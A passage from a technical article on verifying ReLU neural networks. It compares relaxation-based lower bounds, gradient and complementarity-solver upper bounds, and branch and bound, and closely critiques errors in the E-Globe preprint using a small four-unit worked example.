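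These results come from only ten images on one small network, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over to other networks. But α-CROWN's error grew by a factor of 76 when the radius increased tenfold, which is hard to explain by the choice of images.

### Why the bounds loosen with radius and depth

Some of this growth is visible in a single unit. Let its input be centred on c and vary by w in either direction. The unit is stable, and adds no error, until w exceeds |c|. After that, the tallest gap between ReLU and the top of the triangle, at y = 0, is

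(w² − c²)/(2w).

For c = 1, the gap is 0 at w = 1, 0.75 at w = 2 and 4.95 at w = 10. It starts to grow when the unit becomes unstable, and for large w it grows nearly in proportion to w. A larger δ therefore widens the existing triangles and adds new ones. Li and colleagues report that the number of unstable neurons grew rapidly with the radius in their experiments.

*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of radius and depth separately. It replaces every ReLU with the top edge of its triangle, which turns the network into one linear function, and measures how far that function's outputs are from the original network's. On two small trained image classifiers, the average distance grew linearly with the radius.

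One likely reason that result differs from the 76-fold increase is that their smallest non-zero radius was 0.1, the largest in the table above. At that radius, many units had probably already become unstable, and each gap was growing roughly in proportion to its width. Papamichail and colleagues also compared relaxed and real outputs at the same input, averaged over random inputs, whereas a verifier's error is the difference between two minima, which may occur at different inputs.

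Bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the errors of the one before. If a unit adds up 50 inputs with weights of size 0.2, and interval arithmetic gives each input a range of width 1, the sum has a range of width 10. A second layer of such units brings the width to 100, or less if ReLU cuts off part of the ranges in between. Backward passes give tighter bounds because they account for shared inputs, but the unit ranges they rely on still widen with depth.

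Papamichail and colleagues prove that the worst-case distance grows at least exponentially with the number of layers if every weight, multiplied by the slope of its unit's top edge, has size 1 or more. This condition is demanding because the slope is never above 1. The average distance also grew exponentially in the 30 random networks of increasing depth that they generated with weights between −1 and 1. Those networks cannot satisfy the condition, so it is evidently not necessary. The distance probably grew anyway because each unit adds up as many as a hundred inputs. It also kept rising as a share of the interval bound on the output. Random weights are a harsh test, though, and a trained network of the same depth may behave better.

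(Readers of that paper should watch the vocabulary. It calls convex relaxations complete but unsound, whereas Anderson and colleagues, like most of the field, call them sound but incomplete.)

### Semidefinite relaxations

The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately, while semidefinite programs also include products between units. They start from the exact description of ReLU that Kuvshinov and Günnemann used: z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. Each product becomes a separate variable, and these variables form a matrix. For a real run of the network, that matrix is a vector multiplied by its own transpose. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

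In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) explain that this semidefinite relaxation loses precision because its matrix can be a blend of several components, and the constraints have to hold only for the blend, not for each component.

The example network's error is a blend of this kind, with x = 1 and x = −1 mixed three to one. The average input is 0.5 and the third unit's average output is 0.75, the same point that made the triangle bound loose. But the fourth unit outputs 0.5 at x = 1, so its average should be 0.375, and the relaxation allows it to be 0. The original semidefinite relaxation, which Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2018, allows the same combination, and its bound for the example is again −0.425.

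The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative and the products to satisfy the equations between layers. These constraints exclude the inconsistent blend and raise the bound for the example to 0.2, the exact minimum.

Brown and colleagues also require the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it splits into components with no negative entries. Every component then obeys the ReLU constraints, and Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting program is exact. The program is also convex, but the difficulty of the original NP-hard problem is now in the matrix condition, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

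They compared the practical versions on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. The 2018 relaxation was never exact, while the doubly non-negative relaxation often was. Without the non-negativity requirement, the relative error of the doubly non-negative relaxation ranged from 243 to about 51,000. Extra constraints in the earlier methods partly made up for what they lacked, but their median errors were still orders of magnitude larger than those of the doubly non-negative version.

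Large networks are hard to verify this way because the matrix has roughly one row per neuron. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the time for each step of a standard solver grows with the cube. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) shrink the problem by writing the matrix as Y times its transpose, where Y has only two columns. A matrix with 1,000 rows then requires 2,000 variables instead of a million entries.

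The smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's global minimum. That value could exceed f*, so it does not count as a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a certificate, a set of multipliers that proves the solver reached the global minimum.

The tests covered 100 random networks of each shape, all with two inputs and either one hidden layer or several layers of four units. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances. The smaller problem reached the relaxation's minimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the shape, and in 95% for the network with ten hidden units. No wrong answer passed the certificate check.

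In a separate timing test, the direct method ran out of memory at eleven hidden layers of eleven units, while the factorised method still ran. But the certificate search requires solving a semidefinite program of the original size, so the full procedure does not yet scale. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work, along with whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks. For now, the method is promising for computing margins on very small networks, and CROWN and its variants remain the practical choice for larger ones.

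### Cutting planes

Adding constraints to a linear relaxation is a way to tighten it with less computation. Each unstable unit has an indicator s that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, but the relaxation also allows any value between 0 and 1. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that removes some of the points with in-between values but keeps every genuine on/off pattern. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, used such inequalities from a mixed-integer solver. On large networks, the solver may run out of time before it returns any.

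Zhou and colleagues get their cuts from the verifier's own search. Suppose it has proved that f is positive whenever units 1 and 3 are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

s1 + s3 ≥ 1.

The cut applies to the rest of the search, including parts where the verifier has not yet fixed either unit. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, also tries to shorten each cut. If the proof needs only unit 3 to be off, the cut becomes s3 ≥ 1, which excludes more of the search. They report that BICCOS verified more instances than other leading tools on a wide range of benchmarks, including networks too large for the solver's cuts.

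These cuts can make a reported margin too large, even when the verdict is right, because they remove cases that the verifier has proved safe but that real inputs can produce. Suppose a verifier proves the example network safe for x ≥ 0, where the minimum of f is 0.2, and then removes that case. The lowest value of f among the remaining inputs is 0.45. A bound of 0.45 would support the right verdict, but it is higher than f*, which is 0.2. To report a margin, the verifier has to keep the bound for every case it removes and use the lowest bound across all cases. Cuts from a mixed-integer solver that keep every genuine pattern do not have this problem.

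### A fragile network or a loose relaxation

Brown and colleagues point out that a relaxed verifier may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. A low bound could therefore mean that the true margin is small or that the relaxation is loose, and we can't tell which from the bound alone.

Take the example network and replace its third unit with the top edge of that unit's triangle. The result is a genuine ReLU network with three units:

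g(x) = 0.95 − 2.25 ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(x + 0.5) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.5).

CROWN gives a lower bound of −0.55 on the safety margin of both networks, and α-CROWN and the triangle program give −0.425 for both. The −0.425 bound is exact for g, which fails by that amount at its worst input, but the original network is safe by 0.2.

The same ambiguity is much larger on the MNIST network. Li and colleagues' averages suggest that f* was typically about 7 in magnitude. If f* were +7 at δ = 0.1, α-CROWN's average error would put the lower bound near −28.5, but a network with a real violation of 28.5 could have the same lower bound.

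A small improvement from tuning also does not show that a bound is close to f*. On the ten images, tuning the slopes raised CROWN's average bound by 7.2 at δ = 0.1, but the remaining error was five times as large. In the example, tuning could raise the bound only from −0.55 to −0.425, which is still 0.625 below f*.

Running the two small networks at x = 0.5 separates them immediately. The original outputs 0.2 and g outputs −0.425.

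## Upper bounds: the worst input found so far

The value of f at any input in C is an upper bound on the safety margin. A verifier can therefore start from the nominal margin of 0.95, and each further input it tries either lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. For example, running the original network at x = 0.5 proves that its safety margin is at most 0.2.

An upper bound is valid if its input lies in C and f has the reported value when the real network runs on that input. Unlike a lower bound, it doesn't depend on a proof, so the verifier can search for bad inputs with guesswork or rules of thumb. If the search is poor, the bound is still valid, but it may lie far above f*.

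### Gradient descent and its starting point

The standard search is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it to attack image classifiers. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that hurts the classifier, then returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For the specification function f, the step is

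x_new = Π(x − α · sign(∇f(x))),

where ∇f is the gradient, sign keeps only the direction of each entry, and Π moves the result back into C. Mądry and colleagues maximise the loss used in training instead of minimising f. With two classes this makes no difference to the worst input, because the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), which rises whenever f falls. With ten classes the two searches can end at different inputs, but the value of f at either one is an upper bound.

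On the four-unit network with δ = 1 and a step of 0.1, the result depends on the starting point:

| Step | Start at x = −0.2 | f | Start at x = 0.2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

After the third step, each search only moves back and forth around its crease, so the first stops improving at 0.45 and the second at 0.2. Every start to the left of zero leads to 0.45. Starting at x0 = 0 also leads to 0.45 if the software follows the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, because the third unit then counts as off, f appears to rise to the right, and the first step goes left. An attack that starts from the unperturbed input would therefore overestimate this margin by 0.25, however many steps it took.

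The usual remedy is to restart from random points. Half of C leads to the right minimum, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is 1 in 1,024. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust.

Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in C, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. On those networks, a few starts would probably have done almost as well. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. If only one start in a million led to the worst input, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time, and their results would still form a tight cluster.

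### Writing ReLU as a pair of non-negative numbers

Li and colleagues search for bad inputs with a general-purpose optimisation solver. For every unstable unit with input z, their verifier E-Globe introduces two numbers p and q that satisfy

z = p − q,  p ≥ 0,  q ≥ 0,  pq = 0,

and uses p as the unit's output. Optimisers call the last three conditions a complementarity constraint. Since the product is zero, at least one of the two numbers must be zero. If z = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0. If z = −2, then p = 0 and q = 2. No other values are possible, so p always equals max(z, 0).

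The formulation is therefore exact. Unlike in a relaxation, every solution that satisfies the constraints is a real run of the network, and its value of f is an upper bound. The condition pq = 0 is the one Kuvshinov and Günnemann dropped to get a lower bound. Stable units don't need a pair because they are linear throughout C.

Li and colleagues derive the constraints from the fact that ReLU(z) is the non-negative number closest to z. Minimising ½(p − z)² subject to p ≥ 0 gives exactly the conditions above, with q as the multiplier for p ≥ 0. Their main formula is correct, but they print the wrong sign in this derivation and in a small worked example, where the relation amounts to z = p + q.

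Anyone who copies that example will get a wrong answer. It asks for the smallest value of

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − 2 ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.1

for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −2.9, at x = −1. With the plus sign, neither unit's input could be negative, so x = 0.5 would be the only allowed input and the minimum would appear to be 0.1. If the requirement were y > 0, the misprint would turn a violation of 2.9 into a safe verdict.

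### What the solver does

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) used the same formulation earlier, in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*. They first gave a ReLU network directly to IPOPT, a solver for smooth problems. It had not converged after 3,000 iterations, though it converged after 25 on a similar network with a smooth activation function. They suspected that the creases in the ReLU network caused this. Writing each unit as a pair removes the creases from the functions the solver works with, because p − q and pq are both smooth.

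It also avoids the yes-or-no variable that a mixed-integer program needs for each unstable unit. But the problem is still non-convex, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy pq = 0 and their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), does not. A solver like IPOPT therefore guarantees at most a local minimum.

E-Globe also uses IPOPT, an interior-point method that keeps quantities that must be non-negative strictly positive during the search. At a local optimum, certain products must be zero, but IPOPT initially lets them equal a small positive number, which makes the conditions easier to solve. It solves a linear system to find the next step, shortens the step if it would make any of the non-negative quantities negative, and gradually reduces the small number to zero.

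Until late in the interior-point search, p and q can both be positive, so a unit can be partly on and partly off. Gradient descent always works at a real input, where each unit is either on or off, and follows the slope for that one pattern. This difference may help the interior-point method get past some poor local minima, although Li and colleagues offer only the general explanation that the problem is often "benign".

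The reformulation itself doesn't remove any local minima. When pq = 0 holds exactly, x determines every p and q, and a small change in x changes them only slightly. A local minimum of f over C is therefore also a local minimum of the new problem. In the example, x = −0.5 is still a local minimum, and a solver that starts nearby may stop there and return 0.45.

### The solver's tolerance can make a bound invalid

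Solvers work with finite precision, so Li and colleagues replace pq = 0 with pq ≤ t, where t is between 10^−8 and 10^−5. This lets p be slightly larger than ReLU's true output. For an input z, the largest value it allows is

p = (z + √(z² + 4t))/2.

At the example's worst input, x = 0.5, the third unit should output 0.5, but with t = 10^−5 it may output 0.50002. Its weight is −2.5, so the solver can report a minimum of 0.19995. This is below the true minimum of 0.2, so it is not an upper bound.

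The error is larger when a unit's input is close to zero. At z = 0 the formula gives √t, or about 0.003 for t = 10^−5, and later layers can multiply that error. Li and colleagues report that the softened constraint changes the upper bound by less than 10^−5. That may be true of their networks, but the tolerance does not guarantee it, and the example exceeds 10^−5 by a factor of five.

To avoid this error, the verifier discards the solver's value and keeps only its input. It moves the input back into C if rounding has pushed it slightly outside, then runs the real network on it and uses the resulting f as the bound. At x = 0.5 this gives 0.2. The correction takes only one run of the network and matters most when f* is close to zero. If the true minimum were 0.00003, the solver's error of 0.00005 would make its value negative, and the verifier would falsely report that the network is unsafe.

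### Warm starts after a split

E-Globe solves this problem many times, because its search splits C by fixing unstable units on or off. Fixing a unit on sets q = 0 and p = z, and fixing it off sets p = 0 and z = −q. Either way, at most three linear equations replace one complementarity constraint, and the rest of the network stays the same.

The solver can therefore start from its previous solution. It reuses the old values of all the variables and of their multipliers, and it updates only a small part of the linear system. Li and colleagues measured this over five rounds of splitting on one representative case and found that each solve was two to five times faster than a solve from scratch. (Their introduction mentions a speedup of up to an order of magnitude.)

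Splitting can also help a search escape a poor local minimum. Suppose the solver has stopped at x = −0.5 in the example and the verifier then splits on the third unit, whose input is x. The half with that unit on contains only inputs from 0 to 1, where f has a single minimum of 0.2. Both halves lie within C, so 0.2 is an upper bound for the whole problem. E-Globe replaces its current bound only when a new solve finds a lower one.

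### Optimal within one activation pattern

Li and colleagues prove that the local solution is the best possible one for its activation pattern if it satisfies strict complementarity and a standard technical condition on the constraints. Strict complementarity means that exactly one of p and q is positive for every unstable unit, so each unit is clearly on or clearly off. With every unit's state fixed, the search is a linear program, in which every local minimum is global.

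Other patterns may still contain lower values. In the example network with δ = 0.4, x runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and only the third unit is unstable. At x = −0.4, that unit has p = 0 and q = 0.4, so strict complementarity holds. The value there is 0.55, the lowest for any input with the unit off. But with the unit on, f falls to 0.35 at x = 0.4, so the first solution is 0.2 too high even though the theorem applies to it.

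The theorem shows why a solution can't be improved without switching a unit, but it doesn't show that the solver has found the right pattern.

At δ = 1, strict complementarity fails at both of the example's minima because each lies on a crease, where some unit has p = q = 0. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) warns that with such undecided units a solver may stop at a spurious point, from which a small move would still improve the result. Its method fixes every unit that is clearly on or off, gives a yes-or-no variable to each undecided one, and solves the much smaller mixed-integer program that remains. *LEVIS* looks for the nearest violation instead of the deepest one, but it encodes ReLU the same way. It reports runs up to six times faster, with an error of at most 0.004 in its experiments.

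This second step can correct mistakes only about the undecided units. At x = −0.5 in the example, the second unit is undecided while the third and fourth are clearly off. The smaller program would search from −1 to 0 and return −0.5 again, because reaching 0.5 requires the third unit to be on.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found fewer than five undecided units in most cases and never more than ten. There were typically over 25 times as many unstable units. The high dimension of the inputs probably explains part of this. The minimum of a linear function lies at a corner of its region, and with 3,072 input values, most of the constraints that meet at that corner are likely to be limits on single values rather than creases. With so few undecided units, strict complementarity nearly holds on these networks, but as the example with δ = 0.4 shows, even a solution that satisfies it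 fully may be far from f*.

### How close the upper bounds come

The tests used small, fully connected networks. The MNIST network, the same one as in the lower-bound tests, classifies about 97% of images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network has two hidden layers of 256 units and reaches 57%, far below what modern classifiers achieve on that dataset. The table gives the average u − f*, where f* comes from a mixed-integer solver.

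| Dataset | Images | δ | E-Globe | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | not reported |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1 | 0.43 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.204 |

These upper bounds are very good, since even the largest error, 0.43, is only about 4% of |f*| on average. On CIFAR-10, E-Globe's average error was 68 times smaller than gradient descent's at δ = 0.03 and 340 times smaller at δ = 0.01.

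The comparison between E-Globe and α-CROWN in the paper's MNIST tables is weaker than it looks because the errors measure different things. E-Globe's error of 0.43 is how far an upper bound lies above f*, while α-CROWN's 35.53 is how far a lower bound lies below it. Neither method can replace the other, since α-CROWN cannot produce a counterexample and E-Globe's solver cannot prove a network safe.

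Adding these figures gives an average gap of about 36 between α-CROWN's lower bound and E-Globe's upper bound at δ = 0.1. The lower bound accounts for 99% of that gap, so a better upper bound would hardly narrow it on these images.

The comparison with gradient descent is much closer to a fair test, because both methods bound f* from above. Li and colleagues also report that gradient descent produced valid upper bounds for only 42% of the images at δ = 0.03 and 21% at δ = 0.01, against 100% for E-Globe. But every input that gradient descent visits in C gives a valid upper bound, whether or not f is negative there, so they are wrong to say that it fails to give one whenever it finds no counterexample. In the four-unit network, no counterexample exists, and the search from x = −0.2 still gives a valid upper bound of 0.45.

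The 42% and 21% are apparently the shares of images on which gradient descent found a counterexample. E-Globe's 100% is the share of images for which it returned a bound, and gradient descent would also score 100% by that standard. The mistake may affect the average errors too. If Li and colleagues averaged gradient descent's errors only over the images with counterexamples, the two columns cover different sets of images.

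The paper also does not state how many steps or restarts gradient descent was allowed. It took only 0.002 seconds on average, so it could run from 500 starting points in one second. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of time. E-Globe might well still win, since an average error of 0.0005 leaves little room for improvement, but its advantage would probably be smaller.

### Runtime against mixed-integer programming

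For the ten MNIST images at δ = 0.1, E-Globe's upper bound took 1.36 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for the mixed-integer solver. At δ = 0.01, the upper bound took 0.38 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, the relative speed of the two methods depends on the number of yes-or-no variables. The mixed-integer solver finished some of the smallest problems in milliseconds, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that E-Globe is not always faster. Above about 120 variables, the mixed-integer solver was typically a hundred times slower than E-Globe. E-Globe finished within 30 seconds on problems with up to about 180 variables, while many of the mixed-integer runs reached a time limit of 2,500 seconds.

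The two times are not directly comparable, though. A mixed-integer solver that finishes has proved that no lower value exists, and it may have found its best input long before it completed the proof. E-Globe spends its 30 seconds finding an upper bound, without proving that it is the minimum. Comparing the methods as searches requires recording when the mixed-integer solver first reached the value that E-Globe returned.

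The cap also affects the reported errors. When a mixed-integer run stops early, its best value is only another upper bound, so the true f* for that image is unknown. E-Globe's error then measures how close two upper bounds are to each other, and both could be too high.

### Tests with other solvers and networks

GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. GAMS, which sells optimisation software, ran the complementarity formulation with a different local solver on 30 small MNIST networks, using one image and δ = 0.1. The mixed-integer solver reached its 4,000-second limit on seven networks. On four of those, the local solver took under two seconds to find a value at least 3.5 lower. Three of the four had looked robust in the mixed-integer results but turned out to have counterexamples.

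The mixed-integer solver finished on the other 23 networks, so their true minimums are known. The local solver found the true minimum on 11 of them and missed it by between 0.001 and 1.2 on the rest, but its result always had the correct sign. Even a small network can have bad local minima. The largest error was on the smallest network, which has a single hidden layer of ten units. The local solver returned 5.09 there, while the true minimum was 3.89.

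Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the related problem of finding, for a given digit, the closest image that a network confidently classifies as a zero. On networks small enough for the mixed-integer solver to handle well, its results were usually only 1–2% better than the complementarity version's. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the mixed-integer solver proved none of its 100 results optimal within an hour and improved on the starting image in only 42 cases. The complementarity version improved on all 100, in 57 seconds on average.

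The worst failure in the GAMS test was on a network with four hidden layers of 40 units. The local solver returned +5.49, which suggested a comfortable margin, but the mixed-integer solver found an input with f = −1.96. GAMS then restarted the local solver from points spread evenly over C. The second run found a counterexample and the fifth reached −1.96, all in under five seconds. The mixed-integer run on that network hit its time limit, so neither search proves that −1.96 is the minimum.

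## Bringing the bounds together by branch and bound

In the GAMS test, only a lower bound close to −1.96 could have shown that the restarts had found the minimum. A relaxation rarely gets that close on all of C, but it gets tighter on smaller pieces, where fewer units are unstable and the triangles are narrower. Branch and bound, which Land and Doig introduced in 1960, uses this. It splits C into parts, bounds each one, and continues only with the parts that could still contain the worst input.

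### The loop, step by step

Bunel and colleagues set out the general form for neural networks. The verifier keeps a list of parts, each with its own lower bound. It also keeps an incumbent u, the lowest value of f it has found so far, with the input that gives it. The list starts with C as its only part. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a part from the list, usually the one with the smallest lower bound.
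2. Choose an unstable unit and split the part in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.
3. Compute a lower bound for each half with a relaxation, and search each half for a low value of f.
4. If the search finds a value below u, make it the new incumbent.
5. Discard every part whose lower bound is at least u, and keep the others on the list.
6. Set the overall lower bound l to the smallest lower bound on the list, or to u if the list is empty.
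7. Stop if u − l is at most ε.

The overall lower bound has to be the minimum of the bounds on the parts, because the worst input could be in any of them. A lower bound of 3 on one half doesn't limit how low the margin can be in the other half. Discarded parts no longer matter, because none contains a value below the incumbent, and the incumbent can only fall.

The search always ends, because a linear program finds the exact minimum of any part with no unstable units left. To be useful, the search must finish long before it has checked every on/off pattern.

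A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a unit. Bunel and colleagues found that this works well on small problems but poorly on networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers.

### The example network

The best lower bound for the four-unit network over all of C was −0.425. Suppose the first search for a bad input got stuck at x = −0.5, so the incumbent is 0.45 and the gap is 0.875. The verifier now splits on the third unit, ReLU(x), which divides C into a left half from −1 to 0 and a right half from 0 to 1.

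On the left, the third and fourth units are off and only the second is unstable. A line of slope α in place of that unit gives the bound

f(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x + α − 0.05.

At α = 0.5 the line is flat, and the bound is 0.45.

On the right, the first three units are on and only the fourth is unstable. The same replacement gives

f(x) ≥ (3α − 1.5)x + 0.95 − 1.5α,

which is flat at α = 0.5 and gives 0.2.

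A search of the right half finds x = 0.5, which lowers the incumbent to 0.2. The left half cannot contain a value below 0.45, so the verifier discards it. The right half cannot contain a value below 0.2, which the incumbent already attains, so the verifier discards it too. The list is now empty after a single split, and f* is exactly 0.2.

### Discarding at zero or at the incumbent

Most verifiers run this loop only to find the sign of f*. Bunel and colleagues point out that the loop can be adapted for this purpose by simply starting the incumbent at 0. The verifier then discards any part with a positive lower bound and stops at the first input with a negative value, which is a counterexample.

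The two searches behave differently when the bounds are not exact. Suppose the slope tuning on the right half stops at 0.4. The bound is then 0.35 − 0.3x, which falls to 0.05 at x = 1. A verdict search has positive bounds on both halves, so it reports the network safe and stops. A margin search must keep the right half, because 0.05 is below its incumbent of 0.2. Its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.2, so it has proved only a quarter of the margin. It could stop there if ε were 0.2, but with ε = 0.01 it would have to tune the slope further or split the fourth unit, after which f is linear on each piece and both bounds are 0.2.

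A verdict search can still report a lower bound on the margin, here 0.05, if it keeps the bounds of the parts it discards, as with BICCOS's cuts. But it stops refining a part once that part's lower bound turns positive, so the reported bound may be barely above zero even when the true margin is large.

Continuing until the bound reaches the incumbent can take far more work than stopping at zero. Suppose the bound starts at −6 and rises by 0.5 with every split, and the incumbent is 2. The bound reaches zero after 12 splits and the incumbent after 16. If every path in the search were that long, a verdict search would end with 4,096 parts and a margin search with 65,536. Path lengths vary much more in real searches, but the extra depth multiplies the number of parts in the same way.

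The difference is even larger for an unsafe network. One counterexample proves the network unsafe, however small the violation, while a margin search has to prove that no larger violation exists.

We can still bracket the margin f* with a verifier that returns only verdicts, by subtracting a threshold t from the bias of the last layer. A safe verdict at t = 0.1 proves that f* is above 0.1, and a counterexample at t = 0.3 proves that it is at most 0.3. Repeatedly halving the interval then narrows it to any tolerance, as it does for the input-space distance.

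### Errors in E-Globe's printed algorithm

E-Globe gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN and its upper bounds from the complementarity solver. Because the solver is slower, Li and colleagues run it only once every several splits and recommend a schedule that gives the two methods about equal time. Given their running times on the MNIST network at δ = 0.1, this would mean roughly one solve for every twelve lower bounds, and warm starts would allow more frequent solves.

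The algorithm as they print it does not reliably enclose f*. After each split, it sets the overall lower bound to

l ← max{l, bound on one half, bound on the other half}.

On the example network this gives 0.45, the bound on the left half, although f* is 0.2. If the incumbent is still 0.45 because the solver has not run since the start, the gap appears to be zero. The loop then stops and reports a margin of 0.45 as if it were exact, and nothing in the output would alert the user to the error.

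Taking the maximum can also produce a wrong verdict. In the lowered network, whose true margin is −0.1, the two halves have bounds of 0.15 and −0.1, so the maximum is 0.15. If the solver gets stuck at x = −0.5, the incumbent is also 0.15. The gap is then again zero, and the algorithm returns "safe" for a network that fails at x = 0.5.

A maximum does have a proper place in the loop. Once the verifier has proved a lower bound on f*, that bound remains valid, so it can keep the larger of the old overall bound and the new one:

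l ← max{l, smallest bound over all parts}.

This may be what Li and colleagues intended. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use both operations correctly for the input ranges of hidden units. When they split on one unit, they take the smaller of the two lower bounds, since each holds only on its own half. When they try several different splits, each one covers the whole part, so they can keep the best of the results. (Even so, their proof sketch swaps the minimum and the maximum, although the theorem and the algorithm have them the right way round.)

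E-Globe also discards any part whose bound is positive, so replacing the maximum with a minimum would not fully repair it. For example, E-Globe would discard the right half, whose bound is 0.05. Suppose the left half, with a badly tuned slope, has a bound of −0.05 and stays on the list. Splitting it on the second unit raises the bounds of both pieces to 0.45. If the verifier has not kept the 0.05, the minimum over the remaining parts is 0.45, and the reported margin is again too high.

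E-Globe also discards a part when the solver finds a violation in it. This is harmless for a verdict, because one violation is enough to prove the network unsafe, and according to the text E-Globe then stops and reports "unsafe". But it is a mistake when computing a margin, which depends on the worst violation. If the solver stops at x = 0.45 in the lowered network, where f = −0.025, discarding the right half would also discard the worst violation, f = −0.1 at x = 0.5.

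The paper's prose is closer to a correct algorithm. Its appendix bases the overall bounds on "all remaining subdomains", and E-Globe next picks the subdomain with the smallest lower bound. That choice makes sense if the smallest lower bound limits the overall lower bound. But neither the main text nor the appendix uses the word "minimum", and both repeat the rule of discarding at zero. The main text also mentions that a user can ask for the exact gap instead of stopping early, but it does not explain how the discarding should change.

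E-Globe would have to take the minimum over all parts, and discard a part only when its lower bound reaches the incumbent, for the interval to contain f*. When it finds a violation, it should lower the incumbent and keep that part on the list. These errors are in the February 2026 preprint. Li and colleagues promised to publish their code, which may well follow the correct rule. The four-unit network is a quick test, since a correct implementation returns 0.2 and one that follows the printed rule can return 0.45.

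Even a corrected loop does not always deliver the tolerance. E-Globe also stops after a fixed number of rounds, when the gap may still be any size. Li and colleagues call the result an ε-certificate in either case and state that every result comes with an interval of width at most ε. That is true only of runs that stop because the gap has closed. A user should therefore check the final value of u − l and not rely on the ε in the settings. (The printed algorithm never increases its round counter, so read literally it would not stop for this reason at all.)

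### Choosing which unit to split

The example needed only one split because it was the right one. The table gives the best lower bounds after each possible split, with the range of every unit recomputed on each half. (The bound of −0.425 in the β-CROWN example, which also split on the fourth unit, used the old ranges.)

| Unit split | Left half | Right half | Overall lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
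| ReLU(x + 0.5) | 0.45 | −0.217 | −0.217 |
| ReLU(x) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0.033 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

Two of the three splits are enough to prove the network safe, but only the middle one gives the whole margin. With hundreds of unstable units, a poor choice of split adds a lot of computation, especially early in the search, because the verifier then does much the same work in both halves.

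The usual rule for choosing which unit to split is filtered smart branching, or FSB. It gives every unstable unit a quick score that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound, then keeps the best few. For each of these, it computes a fast lower bound as if it had made the split, then picks the unit with the best result.

Li and colleagues add information from the upper bound. The incumbent's input switches each unit on or off, and they expect the true worst input to have a similar pattern. Their score for a part is

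FSB score + λ · (share of unstable units whose state matches the incumbent's pattern),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The idea is reasonable, because the parts that contain the worst input are the last ones whose bounds can reach the incumbent. But the formula does not make clear how the bonus helps to choose between units. Splitting any unit produces one half that agrees with the incumbent on that unit and one that disagrees, so the bonus is much the same for all of them unless it also counts other units that the split happens to fix.

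The best λ probably won't carry over between networks either. The FSB score is based on bounds on f, so it has the same scale problem as the margin, while the share of matching units is always between 0 and 1.

### One hard CIFAR-10 image

Li and colleagues tested the full loop on one CIFAR-10 instance, case 42, for which mixed-integer programming took over 2,000 seconds to find f*. E-Globe's upper bound was close to f* within the first few rounds. Nearly all the later narrowing of the gap came from the lower bound, which rose quickly as the verifier split more units. The lower bound was also the looser of the two on the MNIST images.

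They ran the branching test on the same instance. The lower bound rose faster with the bonus than with plain FSB, and λ = 0.1 worked best of the values they tried. The advantage became pronounced after about 200 rounds and levelled off after about 500, so the bonus would not have helped much on a problem that needs only a few dozen splits.

Li and colleagues tried seven values of the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 1, and the speed-up over mixed-integer programming grew rapidly as ε increased. They reported an overall speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude, which would put the run time for this instance at very roughly 2 to 20 seconds.

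The largest speed-ups come at tolerances that may be too loose to be useful. On the CIFAR-10 images at δ = 0.03, E-Globe's average error was 0.003 and its average relative error was 0.008. A typical |f*| was therefore probably around 0.4, although dividing one average by another gives only a rough estimate. An interval of width 1 would be more than twice that.

The comparison may also favour E-Globe. A mixed-integer solver runs its own branch and bound and can be set to stop at a chosen gap. The paper does not say whether Li and colleagues set the solver to stop at the same ε, so E-Globe may have been allowed to stop early while the solver had to finish the proof. E-Globe also used a GPU to bound many parts at once, and their tests show that this batching raises the lower bounds much faster.

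The curves also depend on which rule the code used for the overall lower bound. If it used the maximum, the gap would seem to shrink faster than it did. All of these results come from one image, so they show what the method can do on a hard case but give little idea of how often it does so.

### Looking more than one split ahead

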